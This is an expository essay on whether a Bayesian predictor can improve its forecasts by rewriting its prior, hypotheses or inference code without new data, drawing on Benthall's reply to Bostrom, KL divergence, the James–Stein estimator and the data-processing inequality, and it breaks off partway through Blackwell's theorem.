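# Can Self-Modification Alone Improve a Bayesian Agent's Predictions?

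## What is being asked, and which parts of a Bayesian predictor could change?

A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses about its environment and revises them by a fixed rule as observations come in. Statisticians use this scheme to estimate unknown quantities, philosophers treat it as a standard for rational belief, and AI researchers use it to model how a learning machine would behave with unlimited computing power. An agent that runs as a program could also, in principle, rewrite that program to change its initial probabilities, add hypotheses, or use a better inference algorithm. How much would such rewriting improve its predictions if it never received another observation?

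The question comes from a dispute about machine intelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a machine that makes itself more intelligent and, with every round, gets better and faster at doing so. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, objected that becoming more intelligent includes becoming better at prediction, and that self-modification alone can improve an agent's predictions only within narrow limits. Benthall then dismissed an "intelligence explosion" as improbable, but the claim about prediction can be judged separately from that conclusion.

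### Bayes' rule on a two-sided problem

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, uses the simple example of a biased coin that lands heads with probability 1/3 or 2/3, with no reason to favour either value. An agent facing this coin has two hypotheses and gives each a starting probability, or prior, of 1/2.

Suppose the coin now lands heads twice. If the heads-heavy hypothesis is true, two heads in a row had a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. If the tails-heavy one is true, the figure is 1/9. Statisticians call these numbers likelihoods, and Bayes' rule combines them with the prior:

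P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here H is a hypothesis and D is the data. The left-hand side is the posterior, the agent's probability for H after seeing D. The denominator P(D) sums likelihood times prior over all hypotheses, which gives 1/2 × 4/9 + 1/2 × 1/9 = 5/18. The posterior is therefore (4/18) / (5/18) = 4/5 for the heads-heavy coin and 1/5 for the tails-heavy coin. Each further head would double the odds in favour of the heads-heavy coin, and each tail would halve them.

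To predict the next flip, the agent averages its hypotheses' predictions, weighted by the posterior: 4/5 × 2/3 + 1/5 × 1/3 = 3/5. This average is the predictive distribution, which can be tested against the actual flips. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that an agent can predict well without first working out which hypothesis is correct, so the coin agent never has to decide which coin it faces.

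### Scoring a prediction

Log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the agent assigned to the actual outcome. It is measured in bits, and lower is better. An agent that assigns 3/5 to heads loses 0.737 bits if the coin lands heads and 1.322 bits if it lands tails. An agent that always assigns 1/2 loses exactly one bit per flip, and one that assigns zero to an outcome that occurs has infinite loss.

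A single score mixes the quality of the prediction with luck. To separate them one needs the true process, the probability distribution that actually generates the observations. If p is the true process and q the agent's predictive distribution, the expected extra log loss from predicting with q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × log₂( p(x) / q(x) )

The sum runs over the possible outcomes x. The result is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p.

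Say the coin really is the heads-heavy one. A predictor that knew this would still lose 0.918 bits per flip on average, because the coin is random and no amount of knowledge about its bias makes it less so. The agent that says 3/5 loses 0.932 bits on average. The gap of 0.014 bits is the KL divergence, and it is all that any improvement to the agent could recover on the next flip. (Hutter works with natural logarithms, so one of his units equals about 1.44 bits.)

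### What stays fixed, and what counts as better

The agent has a fixed record of past observations and fixed hardware. It receives no new data, meaning observations that depend on the environment and were not already among its inputs. It can change everything else through self-modification, which covers any change it makes to its own prior, hypotheses, inference algorithm or code. The agent then issues a new predictive distribution, which is scored on future observations that the agent could not consult when it made the change. The new distribution can draw on the old record, the contents of the original program, and computation. A theorem called the data-processing inequality concerns how much such reworking can add about the world.

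Under the usual Bayesian norm, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, an agent should change its degrees of belief only by Bayesian updating on new evidence. On the usual reading, this means its degrees of belief should stay the same when no new evidence arrives. But this is a norm about rational belief, and it does not settle whether an agent that broke it would predict worse.

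Whether a change improves predictions also depends on whose expectation we use. If the coin agent deletes the tails-heavy hypothesis from its own code after seeing two heads, its probability of heads on the next flip rises from 3/5 to 2/3. The table gives its log loss on that flip, in bits, before and after the deletion.

| Standard of judgement | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own expectation before the deletion (heads 3/5) | 0.971 | 0.985 | +0.014 |
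| Average under the true process, if the coin is heads-heavy | 0.932 | 0.918 | −0.014 |
| Average under the true process, if the coin is tails-heavy | 1.127 | 1.252 | +0.125 |
| This run, if the next flip is heads | 0.737 | 0.585 | −0.152 |
| This run, if the next flip is tails | 1.322 | 1.585 | +0.263 |

By the agent's own estimate, the deletion is a small mistake. The top row is the average of the two rows beneath it, weighted 4/5 and 1/5 by the posterior, so the agent expects that it will probably gain a little but might lose a good deal more. If the coin is heads-heavy, the deletion improves the agent's predictions on average and makes them match the true process exactly. The agent cannot tell which of those two rows applies, because it does not know which coin it has. On the one flip that actually happens, the deletion helps or hurts depending on how the coin lands, whichever coin it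 is.

Hutter formally distinguishes the first two standards. A predictor built on a guess about the world minimises the loss expected under that guess, but its performance is the loss expected under the true process. A single run needs separate treatment because an improbable sequence of observations can lead a sound predictor far from the truth. Rathmanner and Hutter give this as the reason their guarantees for random environments concern expectations. For the same reason, one lucky success is poor evidence that a rewrite improved the predictor. If the coin agent deleted its hypothesis and the coin then came up heads, an engineer could accurately report a gain of 0.152 bits even if the coin were tails-heavy and the agent now faced much larger losses on average.

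### Benthall's four factors

In Bostrom's account of self-improvement, intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power (the effort put into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (the system's resistance to improvement). Bostrom attached no units to either quantity. Benthall proposes to make the idea more definite by looking at a single task, prediction, performed by a Bayesian agent. In this analysis, four things determine how well such an agent predicts, and each has its own bound and recalcitrance.

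| Factor | Bound on performance | Recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the computation | A perfect update | Infinite at the limit |
| Speed of the computation | The limit of the hardware | Infinite at the limit |
| Prior | The true prior | Infinite, unalterable |
| Data | No bound | Unknown |

Many inference algorithms only approximate Bayes' rule numerically. An agent could inspect its algorithm and make it more accurate, but the gains end once its updates match the exact formula. The agent can also test new algorithms and keep the faster ones, but only until it reaches the limit of its hardware, and getting more hardware depends on the world outside it.

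Benthall allows no gains from modifying the prior, even at the start. On this account, a prior is better when it gives higher probability to the true process or to models close to it, the standard used in the second and third rows of the table above. In the Bayesian picture, the prior represents whatever bias the agent did not learn from data. The agent could overwrite these probabilities, but it has already used its data and so has no basis for choosing better ones. Benthall therefore concludes that "there is no way for an intelligent agent to modify its own prior intelligently."

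Data is the only factor that can be improved without limit. More data does not always help, because a biased sample can make a correctly computed posterior predict worse than the prior did. Collecting data requires the agent to interact with what it is trying to predict, so Benthall holds that nobody can assign this factor a recalcitrance without a model of the agent's environment.

The list doesn't include the set of hypotheses separately, but the prior can represent it. Rathmanner and Hutter note that a hypothesis with prior probability zero has no effect on the agent's predictions, so it might as well be absent. Adding a hypothesis therefore amounts to raising its prior above zero, and deleting one, as the coin agent did, amounts to lowering its prior to zero.

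### Ideal, bounded and misspecified agents

Two of the four factors, accuracy and speed, do not apply to an ideal Bayesian agent, which computes every posterior exactly and knows all the logical consequences of what it believes. Philosophers call the second ability logical omniscience. It is largely a by-product of the mathematics. Probability theory spreads an agent's belief over a set of possibilities, and a logical truth holds in all of them, so the axioms require the agent to give it probability 1, however long its shortest proof. The logic of knowledge has the same feature. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* traces it to the convention that an agent knows whatever is true in every world it considers possible. Under that convention, the agent therefore knows every tautology and every consequence of what it knows.

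*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) illustrates how much computation logical omniscience can require with a choice between two options, where the better one depends on whether the 10^100th digit of π is a 1. Under Bayesian decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit and choose accordingly. Known methods need at least 10^100 steps, so a machine performing 10^18 operations a second, roughly the pace of the largest supercomputers, would take about 3 × 10^74 years. No machine, however fast, could settle every question of logical consequence, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is a logical truth. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) remarks that no mortal being has attained logical omniscience or even come near it.

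Any physical agent is therefore a bounded agent, with limited time, memory and algorithms, that can only approximate the exact posterior. It may also be unable to work out what a hypothesis predicts. *Embedded Agency* (2019) stresses that Bayesian testing needs each hypothesis to assign probabilities to observations. If the coin agent considers a third hypothesis, that the flips follow the binary digits of π from position 10^100 onwards, it can state the hypothesis in one line but cannot compute the predictions, so it has no likelihood to put into Bayes' rule. A bounded agent's probabilities may also be inconsistent with one another, since, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) observes, obeying the laws of probability itself takes computation.

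An agent that isn't omniscient can learn from old observations by working out what its hypotheses entail. In 1915 Einstein compared his new theory of general relativity with an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. Without making any new observations, he worked out on paper that his theory entailed the old figures and Newton's did not, and he became more confident in his theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his increased confidence as justified and presents the episode as a problem for the norm that beliefs change only with new evidence. An ideal agent with general relativity among its hypotheses would already have known that the theory entailed those figures.

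A Bayesian agent with perfect computation can still fail in one way. Its model may be misspecified, meaning that its set of hypotheses does not contain the true process. Rathmanner and Hutter's guarantees exclude this case by assumption, since their only restriction on the set is that it must contain the true process. Suppose the coin lands heads nine times in ten, but the agent's only hypotheses are that the probability of heads is 1/3 or 2/3. The agent will become almost certain of 2/3 and will still predict 2/3 after a million flips, even though it computes every posterior exactly, and faster hardware would not correct the error.

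A machine in the real world tends to have both defects. It is a small part of the environment it predicts, so it cannot store a complete description of that environment, and it could not compute the consequences of such a description even if it had one.

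## Can an ideal Bayesian agent gain by changing its prior?

An ideal Bayesian agent already calculates correctly and has worked out every consequence of its beliefs, so it could rewrite only its prior or the posterior it has computed from that prior and its observations. It expects any rewrite that changes its predictions to make them worse, and under log loss it can calculate exactly how much worse.

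### The expected cost of switching

Suppose the agent currently predicts with a distribution p and is considering another distribution q. If outcome x occurs, p loses log₂(1/p(x)) bits and q loses log₂(1/q(x)) bits. The agent thinks x will occur with probability p(x), so it weights each difference by p(x) and adds them up:

expected cost = Σ p(x) × [log₂(1/q(x)) − log₂(1/p(x))] = Σ p(x) × log₂( p(x) / q(x) ) = KL(p‖q)

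KL divergence is never negative because the natural logarithm of a positive number y is at most y − 1, and equals it only when y = 1. Setting y = q(x)/p(x) and averaging with the weights p(x) gives

Σ p(x) × ln( q(x) / p(x) ) ≤ Σ q(x) − Σ p(x) = 0

The left-hand side is the negative KL divergence, measured in nats. The agent therefore expects switching to q to make its predictions worse, unless q is the distribution it already has.

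An agent that gives rain a probability of 0.7 expects to lose 0.88 bits. If it changed the probability to 0.9, it would expect to lose 1.10 bits, because its loss on a dry day would be 3.32 bits and it still thinks the chance of a dry day is 0.3. If it actually rains on nine such days in ten, the change cuts the average loss from 0.64 bits to 0.47. The change helps whenever the true frequency of rain is above about 0.81, but the agent's own estimate is 0.7, so it has no reason to make the change.

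The result depends on how one scores the predictions. *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) defines a strictly proper measure of accuracy as one under which an agent with any probabilistic set of beliefs expects those beliefs to be the most accurate. Log loss qualifies, but some natural-looking scores do not. If the penalty were 1 minus the probability given to what happened, the rain agent would expect a penalty of 0.42 if it kept 0.7 and only 0.30 if it claimed to be certain of rain. It would therefore modify itself to be certain of rain without having learned anything about the weather.

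### Self-endorsement and trust

David Lewis studied this kind of self-assessment in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). He treats an inductive method as a systematic way of getting from evidence to degrees of belief. One can use such a method to estimate the accuracy of inductive methods, including itself. Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimates, it is at least as accurate as any of its rivals.

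He argues that nobody can stably trust a method that lacks this property, and he compares methods to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines. If a reader trusts one magazine completely and it ranks a competitor above itself, the reader should switch to the competitor. Similarly, an agent should adopt another distribution if its own probabilities imply that the other would predict better. By the derivation above, the probabilities of an ideal agent that scores itself by log loss never imply this.

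But a bad method can still pass when it is used to judge itself. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who checks whether her crystal ball is reliable by looking into it, and sees the answer "Yes". An agent that calculates its expected log loss from its own probabilities will likewise favor keeping them, even if they are badly wrong. Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.01 when the true frequency is 0.9. By its own estimate, moving to 0.9 would raise its average loss by 3.2 bits per forecast. In fact, the move would lower it by 5.5 bits.

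Lewis hoped that immodesty might at least narrow the choice among the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's family of prediction methods. These methods add λ imaginary observations, spread evenly over the possible kinds, to the real ones and use the combined frequencies as probabilities. If a coin has been flipped once and landed heads, the probability of heads on the next flip is 2/3 with λ = 2, 6/11 with λ = 10, and 1 with λ = 0.

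Lewis measured accuracy by the squared error of estimated frequencies and concluded that exactly one of Carnap's methods was immodest. When the sample was empty or contained only one kind of thing, that method was λ = 0, which becomes certain after a single flip. Lewis considered this plainly unreasonable, and he preferred to give up the accuracy measure rather than the requirement of immodesty. Under log loss on the next flip, every one of Carnap's methods is immodest, because each supplies a probability, and any probability minimizes the expected loss calculated from it. The requirement therefore doesn't distinguish λ = 0 from the more cautious methods.

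### Planning to depart from Bayes' rule

An agent could also plan a rewrite in advance and make it depend on what it sees. For example, before the first flip, the two-coin agent might decide to delete the tails-heavy hypothesis if the coin lands heads, and the heads-heavy one if it lands tails. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, considered such plans in general. They gave the agent an epistemic utility function, a score that depends on its degrees of belief and the actual state of the world. They proved that, under conditions they defend independently, conditionalisation (updating by Bayes' rule) is the unique updating rule that maximises expected epistemic utility.

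The proof extends the earlier derivation by sorting the possible states of the world into groups according to what the agent would observe in each. Within a group, the agent's old probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, are its conditional probabilities. Under a strictly proper score, these have a better expected score, calculated with those same probabilities, than any alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* establishes this step for each piece of evidence the agent gave a positive probability. Adding up the groups, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is, gives the result for the whole plan. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) uses the same summation for plans about how to act.

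For the two-coin agent, the planned deletion is worse than ignoring the first flip. If the agent conditionalises on the first flip, it will assign probability 5/9 to a repeat of that result, and it expects to lose 0.991 bits on the second flip. If it ignores the first flip, it will assign 1/2 and lose exactly 1 bit. If it deletes a hypothesis, it will assign 2/3 and expects to lose 1.029 bits.

In the limiting case where an agent will receive no new data, every state it thinks possible belongs to a single group, and conditionalising on that group leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

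### An agent unsure of its own rationality

These theorems compare an agent's probabilities with other specific distributions. An agent might instead doubt whether its probabilities are the ones its evidence supports. The philosophers David Christensen and Adam Elga examined such doubts with a puzzle about an unmarked clock, adapted from Timothy Williamson.

In a simplified version, a woman glances at a clock that has no markings and a single hand, which jumps from minute to minute. Suppose it is rational for her to give probability 1/2 to the hand's actual position and 1/4 to each neighbouring one. The hand points to minute 20, and she responds rationally. She knows her probabilities but isn't certain that they are rational. If the hand were at 19 or 21, the rational probability for 20 would be only 1/4. So by her own probabilities, the 1/2 she gives to 20 is as likely to be too high as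 to be right, and it cannot be too low.

She also expects the rational distribution to predict better than her own. Hers has an expected loss of 1.5 bits. The rational distribution, whichever it is, assigns probability 1/2 to the hand's true position, so it loses exactly 1 bit. She therefore appears able to gain half a bit by adopting the rational distribution, which would be an exception to self-endorsement.

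But she cannot get this gain by rewriting her probabilities. "The rational distribution" refers to different probabilities depending on where the hand is, so she would have to know the hand's position to write down the right ones. The KL formula still applies to any specific probabilities she might choose, so she expects to lose by switching to them. A second look at the clock would help, but only by giving her new data.

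*Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* argues that the puzzle doesn't bear on ideal agents. It claims that an ideal agent can make random errors but never systematic ones, and that Christensen and Elga overlook this. An estimate that may be too high but is never too low does look systematically wrong. If the objection succeeds, the woman at the clock is not an ideal agent. If it fails, there may be ideal agents who doubt their own rationality, but they still can't use that doubt to improve their forecasts.

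### How much a better prior is worth

So far the agent has judged its prior by its own expectation. The true process may favour a different prior, and one can calculate the most that such a prior would save. Let w be the prior weight the agent gives to the true process μ. The agent's probability for a whole sequence of observations is a weighted sum over its hypotheses, which Hutter calls a Bayes mixture and writes as ξ. Since no term in the sum is negative, ξ is at least as large as the single term for the true process:

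ξ(x₁…xₙ) ≥ w × μ(x₁…xₙ)

Log losses add up over successive predictions, because the probabilities multiply. The agent's total loss is therefore log₂(1/ξ(x₁…xₙ)), while a predictor that knew the true process would have a total loss of log₂(1/μ(x₁…xₙ)). Subtracting gives

excess loss = log₂( μ(x₁…xₙ) / ξ(x₁…xₙ) ) ≤ log₂(1/w)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on n, so the bound covers the whole future. Hutter proves the bound for expected loss in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*. For log loss, the inequality above also holds on every individual sequence.

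An agent that already has a record starts from its posterior, so the posterior weight of the true process replaces w. By Bayes' rule, that weight is w × μ(record)/ξ(record). Taking logarithms shows that the limit on future excess loss is the original limit minus the excess loss so far. The two-coin agent began with a weight of 1/2 on each coin, so its limit was 1 bit. If the coin is heads-heavy, the agent's loss on the two heads was 0.68 bits more than that of a predictor that knew the bias, and at most 0.32 bits of excess loss remain. If the coin is tails-heavy, the two heads were misleading, so the agent's weight on the true coin fell to 1/5 and its limit rose to 2.32 bits.

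Suppose a lock has ten switches, each either up or down. An agent that gives equal weight to all 1,024 possible settings predicts the switches one by one. It assigns probability 1/2 to each switch being up and loses 10 bits in total, which is log₂(1,024). Once it has seen all ten switches, it knows the setting and loses nothing more. Now suppose that, before it starts, the agent moves half of its total weight to one setting and divides the other half equally among the remaining 1,023.

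| Total log loss, in bits | Equal weights | Half on the favourite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The favourite is the true setting | 10 | 1 | −9 |
| Another setting is true | 10 | 11.00 | +1.00 |
| Expected under equal weights | 10 | 10.99 | +0.99 |

The agent would save 9 bits if it happened to favour the right setting, but it gives that a probability of 1 in 1,024. Otherwise it would use about 1 extra bit. The bottom row is again a KL divergence, this time between the old prior and the new one.

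The limit of log₂(1/w) holds if the agent either updates on each outcome as it arrives or issues a single joint forecast for the whole future sequence. A joint forecast can include the prediction that if the next hundred flips are mostly heads, the hundred after that will be too. If the two-coin agent must instead give a separate probability for each future flip without seeing any results, it will give 3/5 every time. With a heads-heavy coin, it then loses an extra 0.0137 bits per flip indefinitely, or about 13,700 bits over a million flips. A better prior helps such an agent far more, because the agent gets no new data to correct the old one.

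The limit also does not determine when the losses occur. A set of 1,024 hypotheses might agree on every observation for a century and then each predict a different outcome for one decisive event, and the agent would incur all 10 bits of loss at once. Hutter notes that bounds on total loss give no guarantee for the next prediction.

A poor prior can do more harm under other measures of loss. Hutter shows that if the agent has to name the next outcome, it makes at most 2 ln(1/w) + 2√(L × ln(1/w)) more errors than a predictor that knows the true process, where L is the number of errors that predictor makes. With w = 1/1,024 and L = 1,000, the bound is about 180 extra errors. Raising w to 1/2 would lower it to about 54. Here the possible benefit of a better prior keeps growing with the length of the sequence, though more slowly than L.

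When the hypotheses form a continuum, such as every possible bias of a coin between 0 and 1, no single bias has a positive weight, only a density. The excess log loss then grows without limit, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of flips. By a formula that Hutter gives, an agent that starts with a uniform density and faces a fair coin has an excess loss of about 9 bits after a million flips. Doubling the prior density around the true bias would have saved 1 of those bits, and the saving would stay at about 1 bit however many flips followed.

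### Improvements with no downside

Favouring one setting of the lock helps in one environment and hurts in the others. Statisticians call a rule admissible, and Hutter calls it Pareto-optimal, if no other rule does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proves that a Bayes mixture has this property for log loss and for every loss of the kind used in decision problems, so under these losses no rewrite can help in some environments without hurting in at least one other.

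The mixture by construction has the lowest expected loss when the hypotheses are averaged with the agent's own weights. Because those weights are all positive, a rival that did at least as well as the mixture under every hypothesis, and strictly better under one, would have a strictly lower expected loss than the mixture. Therefore no such rival exists.

By the same averaging, when the weights are equal, a gain of any number of bits in one environment means a total loss of at least as many in the others. If the lock agent doubles the weight of its favourite setting, it gains 1 bit there and loses about 1.44 bits summed over the other 1,023 settings. If it gives the favourite half the total weight, it gains 9 bits and loses about 1,022. With unequal weights, a small loss under a hypothesis the agent considers likely can allow a large gain under one it considers unlikely.

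Hutter regards admissibility as a minimum requirement, since one may well accept a small loss in a few environments in exchange for a large improvement in many. Even a very foolish prior produces an admissible predictor if it gives positive weight to every hypothesis.

An agent could gain little more by abandoning Bayes' rule than by changing its prior. *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors* (2018) proves that, for any predictor and any set of candidate processes, some Bayesian predictor with a discrete prior on that set matches the given predictor's cumulative loss to within a term of order log n after n steps, whichever candidate is true.

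There is, however, a famous case in which a standard statistical method does have a rival that beats it everywhere. Suppose a statistician measures ten unknown quantities once each, with independent, normally distributed errors of variance 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement, and the expected total squared error is then 10 whatever the true values are. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein proposed multiplying all ten measurements by

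1 − 8/S, where S is the sum of their squares

If S is 20, for instance, every estimate shrinks to 60% of the measured value. The expected total error of this method is 10 − 64 × E[1/S], where E[1/S] is the average value of 1/S over repeated measurements. Since 1/S is always positive, the expected total error is below 10 for every possible set of true values. If all the true values are zero, E[1/S] is 1/8 and the expected total error is 2. The advantage gets smaller as the true values move away from zero. At a distance of 10 from the origin, the expected total error is about 9.4. The guarantee applies only to the total error, so the estimate of an individual quantity can get worse.

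A program that used the obvious method could modify itself to use the James–Stein method and improve in every environment, without any new observations. This doesn't contradict the theorem on mixtures, because the obvious method does not come from a genuine prior. It is what Bayes' rule would yield from a "prior" spread evenly over an infinite range, whose total probability would be infinite instead of 1. The proof by averaging fails for such a prior because it would have to compare two infinite totals. An ideal Bayesian agent can't improve this way, because its prior sums to 1, but many working statistical programs use such improper priors and may be able to.

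### No free lunch

Even if every positive prior is admissible, it does not follow that all priors are equally good. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 for search and optimisation, can seem to imply that they are. Hutter derives a counterpart for prediction, which shows that all predictors make the same number of errors when averaged uniformly over environments.

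The simplest version takes all binary sequences of length 20 and gives them equal weight. Whatever the first 19 digits are, exactly one sequence continues with a 0 and exactly one with a 1. A predictor that has to name the next digit is therefore wrong half the time on average, however it works, and the same is true at each earlier step. Every predictor averages 10 errors in 20. (Under log loss the predictors are not quite equal. One that always says 1/2 loses 20 bits, and any other loses more on average.)

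The theorem depends on the equal weights, which amount to a prior that treats the digits as independent flips of a fair coin. Under this prior, past digits carry no information about future ones, so an agent that had seen nineteen 1s in a row would still give the next 1 a probability of 1/2. Someone who thinks the world contains regularities therefore rejects the theorem's assumption.

Instead of weighting all sequences equally, an agent could reserve half of its total weight for 1,024 sequences with some simple pattern. It would then lose about 11 bits on each of those, down from 20, and about 1 bit more than before on each of the million or so others. Hutter defends such trades, arguing that most environments are completely random and of no interest, so doing slightly worse in each of them can allow very good performance in the few that have structure. The trade helps if the world has that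 kind of structure. But an agent with equal weights believes that it almost certainly doesn't, so it expects the change to increase its loss by 0.99 bits, just as with the lock.

### Can an agent improve its prior "intelligently"?

Benthall holds that an ideal Bayesian agent cannot gain by changing its prior. This is right if the agent has a genuine prior and an intelligent change is one it can expect to gain from. The result is slightly stronger than his term "infinite recalcitrance" suggests, since that term implies only that effort spent on the prior achieves nothing, whereas the agent expects any change that alters its predictions to do harm.

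His own argument for the claim is weaker. He says that intelligence in prediction means using data well, not being "accidentally gifted" with correct beliefs. But the James–Stein method uses no prior information about where the true values lie, and it does not help by accident. The agent cannot deliberately improve its prior because the prior is a proper probability distribution and the score is strictly proper. If either condition fails, an agent may have a good reason to change its prior.

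A change to the prior can improve the agent's predictions even if the agent had no reason to make it. Suppose there are 1,024 copies of the lock agent, and each moves half its prior weight to a different one of the 1,024 settings. One copy will save 9 bits, and the others will each lose about 1. Keeping only the copy that gained would give a better predictor, but choosing it requires information about the lock's actual setting. Before anyone looks at the lock, the sensible way to combine the copies is to average their priors, which gives the equal weighting they all started with.

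A harder case for Benthall is a prior that leaves out information the agent has already stored. Suppose the lock agent's programmers gave it equal weights, but its memory also contains a manual stating that the first switch is always up. If the agent trusts the manual, it can intelligently rule out half of the settings and save 1 bit. Hutter describes the general procedure, which is to start from an objective prior, make all past experience explicit, and use the resulting posterior as the new prior. An ideal agent would have done this already. A real program that changes its prior this way is updating late on old data, and in Benthall's scheme the change belongs under the accuracy of the computation.

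The bound on excess loss also affects how much Benthall's claim matters. He says that successful inference depends crucially on the prior. That is true when data are scarce, or when the agent has to make a large forecast without seeing any results. But suppose the prior gave the true process some weight, and the record has raised that weight to 0.99. A perfect prior would then reduce the total future loss of an agent that keeps updating by less than 0.015 bits, so the agent's inability to improve its prior hardly limits its predictions.

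## Can reprocessing the same observations add information about the world?

Most real programs are far from ideal, and rewriting one can make it predict better. The data-processing inequality limits this improvement. If a program's only source of information about its environment is a fixed record of observations, then no matter how it rewrites itself, its internal state cannot carry more information about the environment than the record does.

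### The inequality and its proof

Let W be some fact about the environment that the agent wants to predict, such as tomorrow's weather. Let D be the record and Z the agent's internal state after it has finished rewriting itself. The mutual information between W and D is the number of bits by which knowing D reduces uncertainty about W, on average:

I(W; D) = H(W) − H(W | D)

Here H(W), the entropy of W, is the average log loss of the best forecaster who has not seen the record, and H(W | D) is the average log loss of the best forecaster who has. Mutual information is never negative, because it is also the KL divergence between the actual joint distribution of W and D and the one they would have if they were independent.

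The environment affects the record, and the record affects the internal state:

W → D → Z

The arrows mean that learning Z does not change the probabilities of W for anyone who already knows D, so I(W; Z | D) = 0.

The proof adds up the information that D and Z jointly carry about W in two ways, starting either with D or with Z:

I(W; D, Z) = I(W; D) + I(W; Z | D)

I(W; D, Z) = I(W; Z) + I(W; D | Z)

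The last term of the first line is zero, so I(W; D) = I(W; Z) + I(W; D | Z). The term I(W; D | Z) is an average of KL divergences and cannot be negative. Therefore

I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; D)

The difference between the two sides is whatever information about W the record contains and the internal state has lost.

Z includes the agent's code as well as its beliefs. An agent might replace its inference algorithm, use the new one to write a third, and continue for a million rounds. Every version would still depend only on the record and on earlier versions, so the chain would hold for the last one. Random changes to the code don't break the chain if the random numbers have no connection to W beyond what the record already contains. A stored table of random digits meets this condition, but electrical noise that varies with room temperature doesn't if the agent is trying to predict that temperature. The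 chain also holds if the agent mutates its code at random and keeps the versions that best fit its record, but it breaks if the agent chooses between them by running new tests against the environment.

In *Information mechanics*, Isomura (2026) applies the same chain to brains and machines and concludes that internal dynamics "can redistribute information about hidden causes, but cannot create it." The expected loss from changing a prior depended on the agent's own probabilities, which may be badly wrong, but the data-processing inequality holds for every joint distribution of W and D, including the true one. It therefore also limits bounded agents and agents with misspecified models.

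### Three signals about one bit

Suppose a fair coin toss sets a hidden bit to 0 or 1, and an agent receives three signals about it and no other evidence. Each signal matches the bit with probability 0.8, and the errors are independent.

A crude agent that used only the first signal would guess correctly 80% of the time. Its uncertainty would fall from 1 bit to 0.722 bits, the entropy of an 80–20 choice, so the first signal carries 0.278 bits about the hidden value.

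If the agent rewrites itself to take a majority vote of the three signals, it will be right when all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), which is 89.6% of the time. The result of the vote carries 0.518 bits of information.

The vote discards whether the signals were unanimous. They all agree 52% of the time, and by Bayes' rule the favoured value then has a probability of 0.512/0.52 = 64/65. In the other 48% of cases the signals split two to one, and the favoured value has a probability of only 4/5. The remaining uncertainty is 0.115 bits in the unanimous cases and 0.722 bits in the split ones, for an average of 0.52 × 0.115 + 0.48 × 0.722 = 0.406 bits. The full posterior therefore carries all 1 − 0.406 = 0.594 bits of information that the record contains about the hidden bit.

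| What the agent uses | Correct guesses | Information, in bits | Lowest average log loss, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| First signal | 80% | 0.278 | 0.722 |
| Majority vote | 89.6% | 0.518 | 0.482 |
| Full posterior | 89.6% | 0.594 | 0.406 |

No rewriting can raise the accuracy above 89.6%. The best possible guess is right with probability 64/65 when the signals agree and 4/5 when they split, so its overall accuracy is 0.52 × 64/65 + 0.48 × 4/5 = 0.896. Guessing at random some of the time can only lower this. The crude agent can gain at most 9.6 percentage points. An agent that already takes the majority vote cannot gain any accuracy, but it could reduce its log loss by another 0.075 bits by being more confident when the signals agree.

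An agent can reach the limit by storing only how many of the three signals were 1. *Algorithmic Statistics*, by Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, uses the standard term "sufficient statistic" for a summary like this, which keeps all the information in the data about the unknown quantity.

Xie, in lecture slides on information theory, sums up the data processing inequality as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." That is true of an agent that already uses the full posterior, but an agent that uses the data crudely can improve its predictions a lot by processing the same data slightly better.

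### Lucky changes

The inequality concerns averages, so a rewrite that loses information can still help in a single run, just as deleting a hypothesis could improve the coin agent's prediction on a lucky flip. If an agent switches from the majority vote back to the first signal alone, the switch makes a right answer wrong 12.8% of the time (when the first signal is wrong and the other two are right) and corrects a wrong answer 3.2% of the time (when only the first signal is right).

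Even a sound observation can leave an agent less certain. After two signals that read 1, the agent gives the value 1 a probability of 16/17, with 0.32 bits of uncertainty. If the third signal reads 0, the probability falls to 4/5 and the uncertainty rises to 0.72 bits. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a similar example and points out that the information from a particular outcome can be negative, although the average over all outcomes never is.

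### Blackwell's theorem

A signal that carries more information about the world can be less useful for a particular decision. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that can be described as a repair shop. A machine is sound with probability 3/8, has fault A with probability 3/8, and has fault B with probability 1/4. The mechanic must choose between two repairs, and earns one point for matching the repair to the fault and nothing if the machine was sound. One gauge provides 0.31 bits of information about the machine's condition and another provides 0.66, yet the mechanic averages 1/2 point with the first and only 3/8 with the second. The second gauge is good at detecting sound machines but worse than the first at detecting fault A.

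Could reprocessing a record then reduce the number of bits and still help with some decision? A theorem named after the statistician David Blackwell rules this out. It compares experiments, meaning any sources of signals about an unknown state. A garbling of an experiment is a new signal that someone produces from the old one by a fixed procedure, possibly a random one, without looking at the state again. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the theorem as the equivalence of three conditions:

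- Z is a garbling of D.
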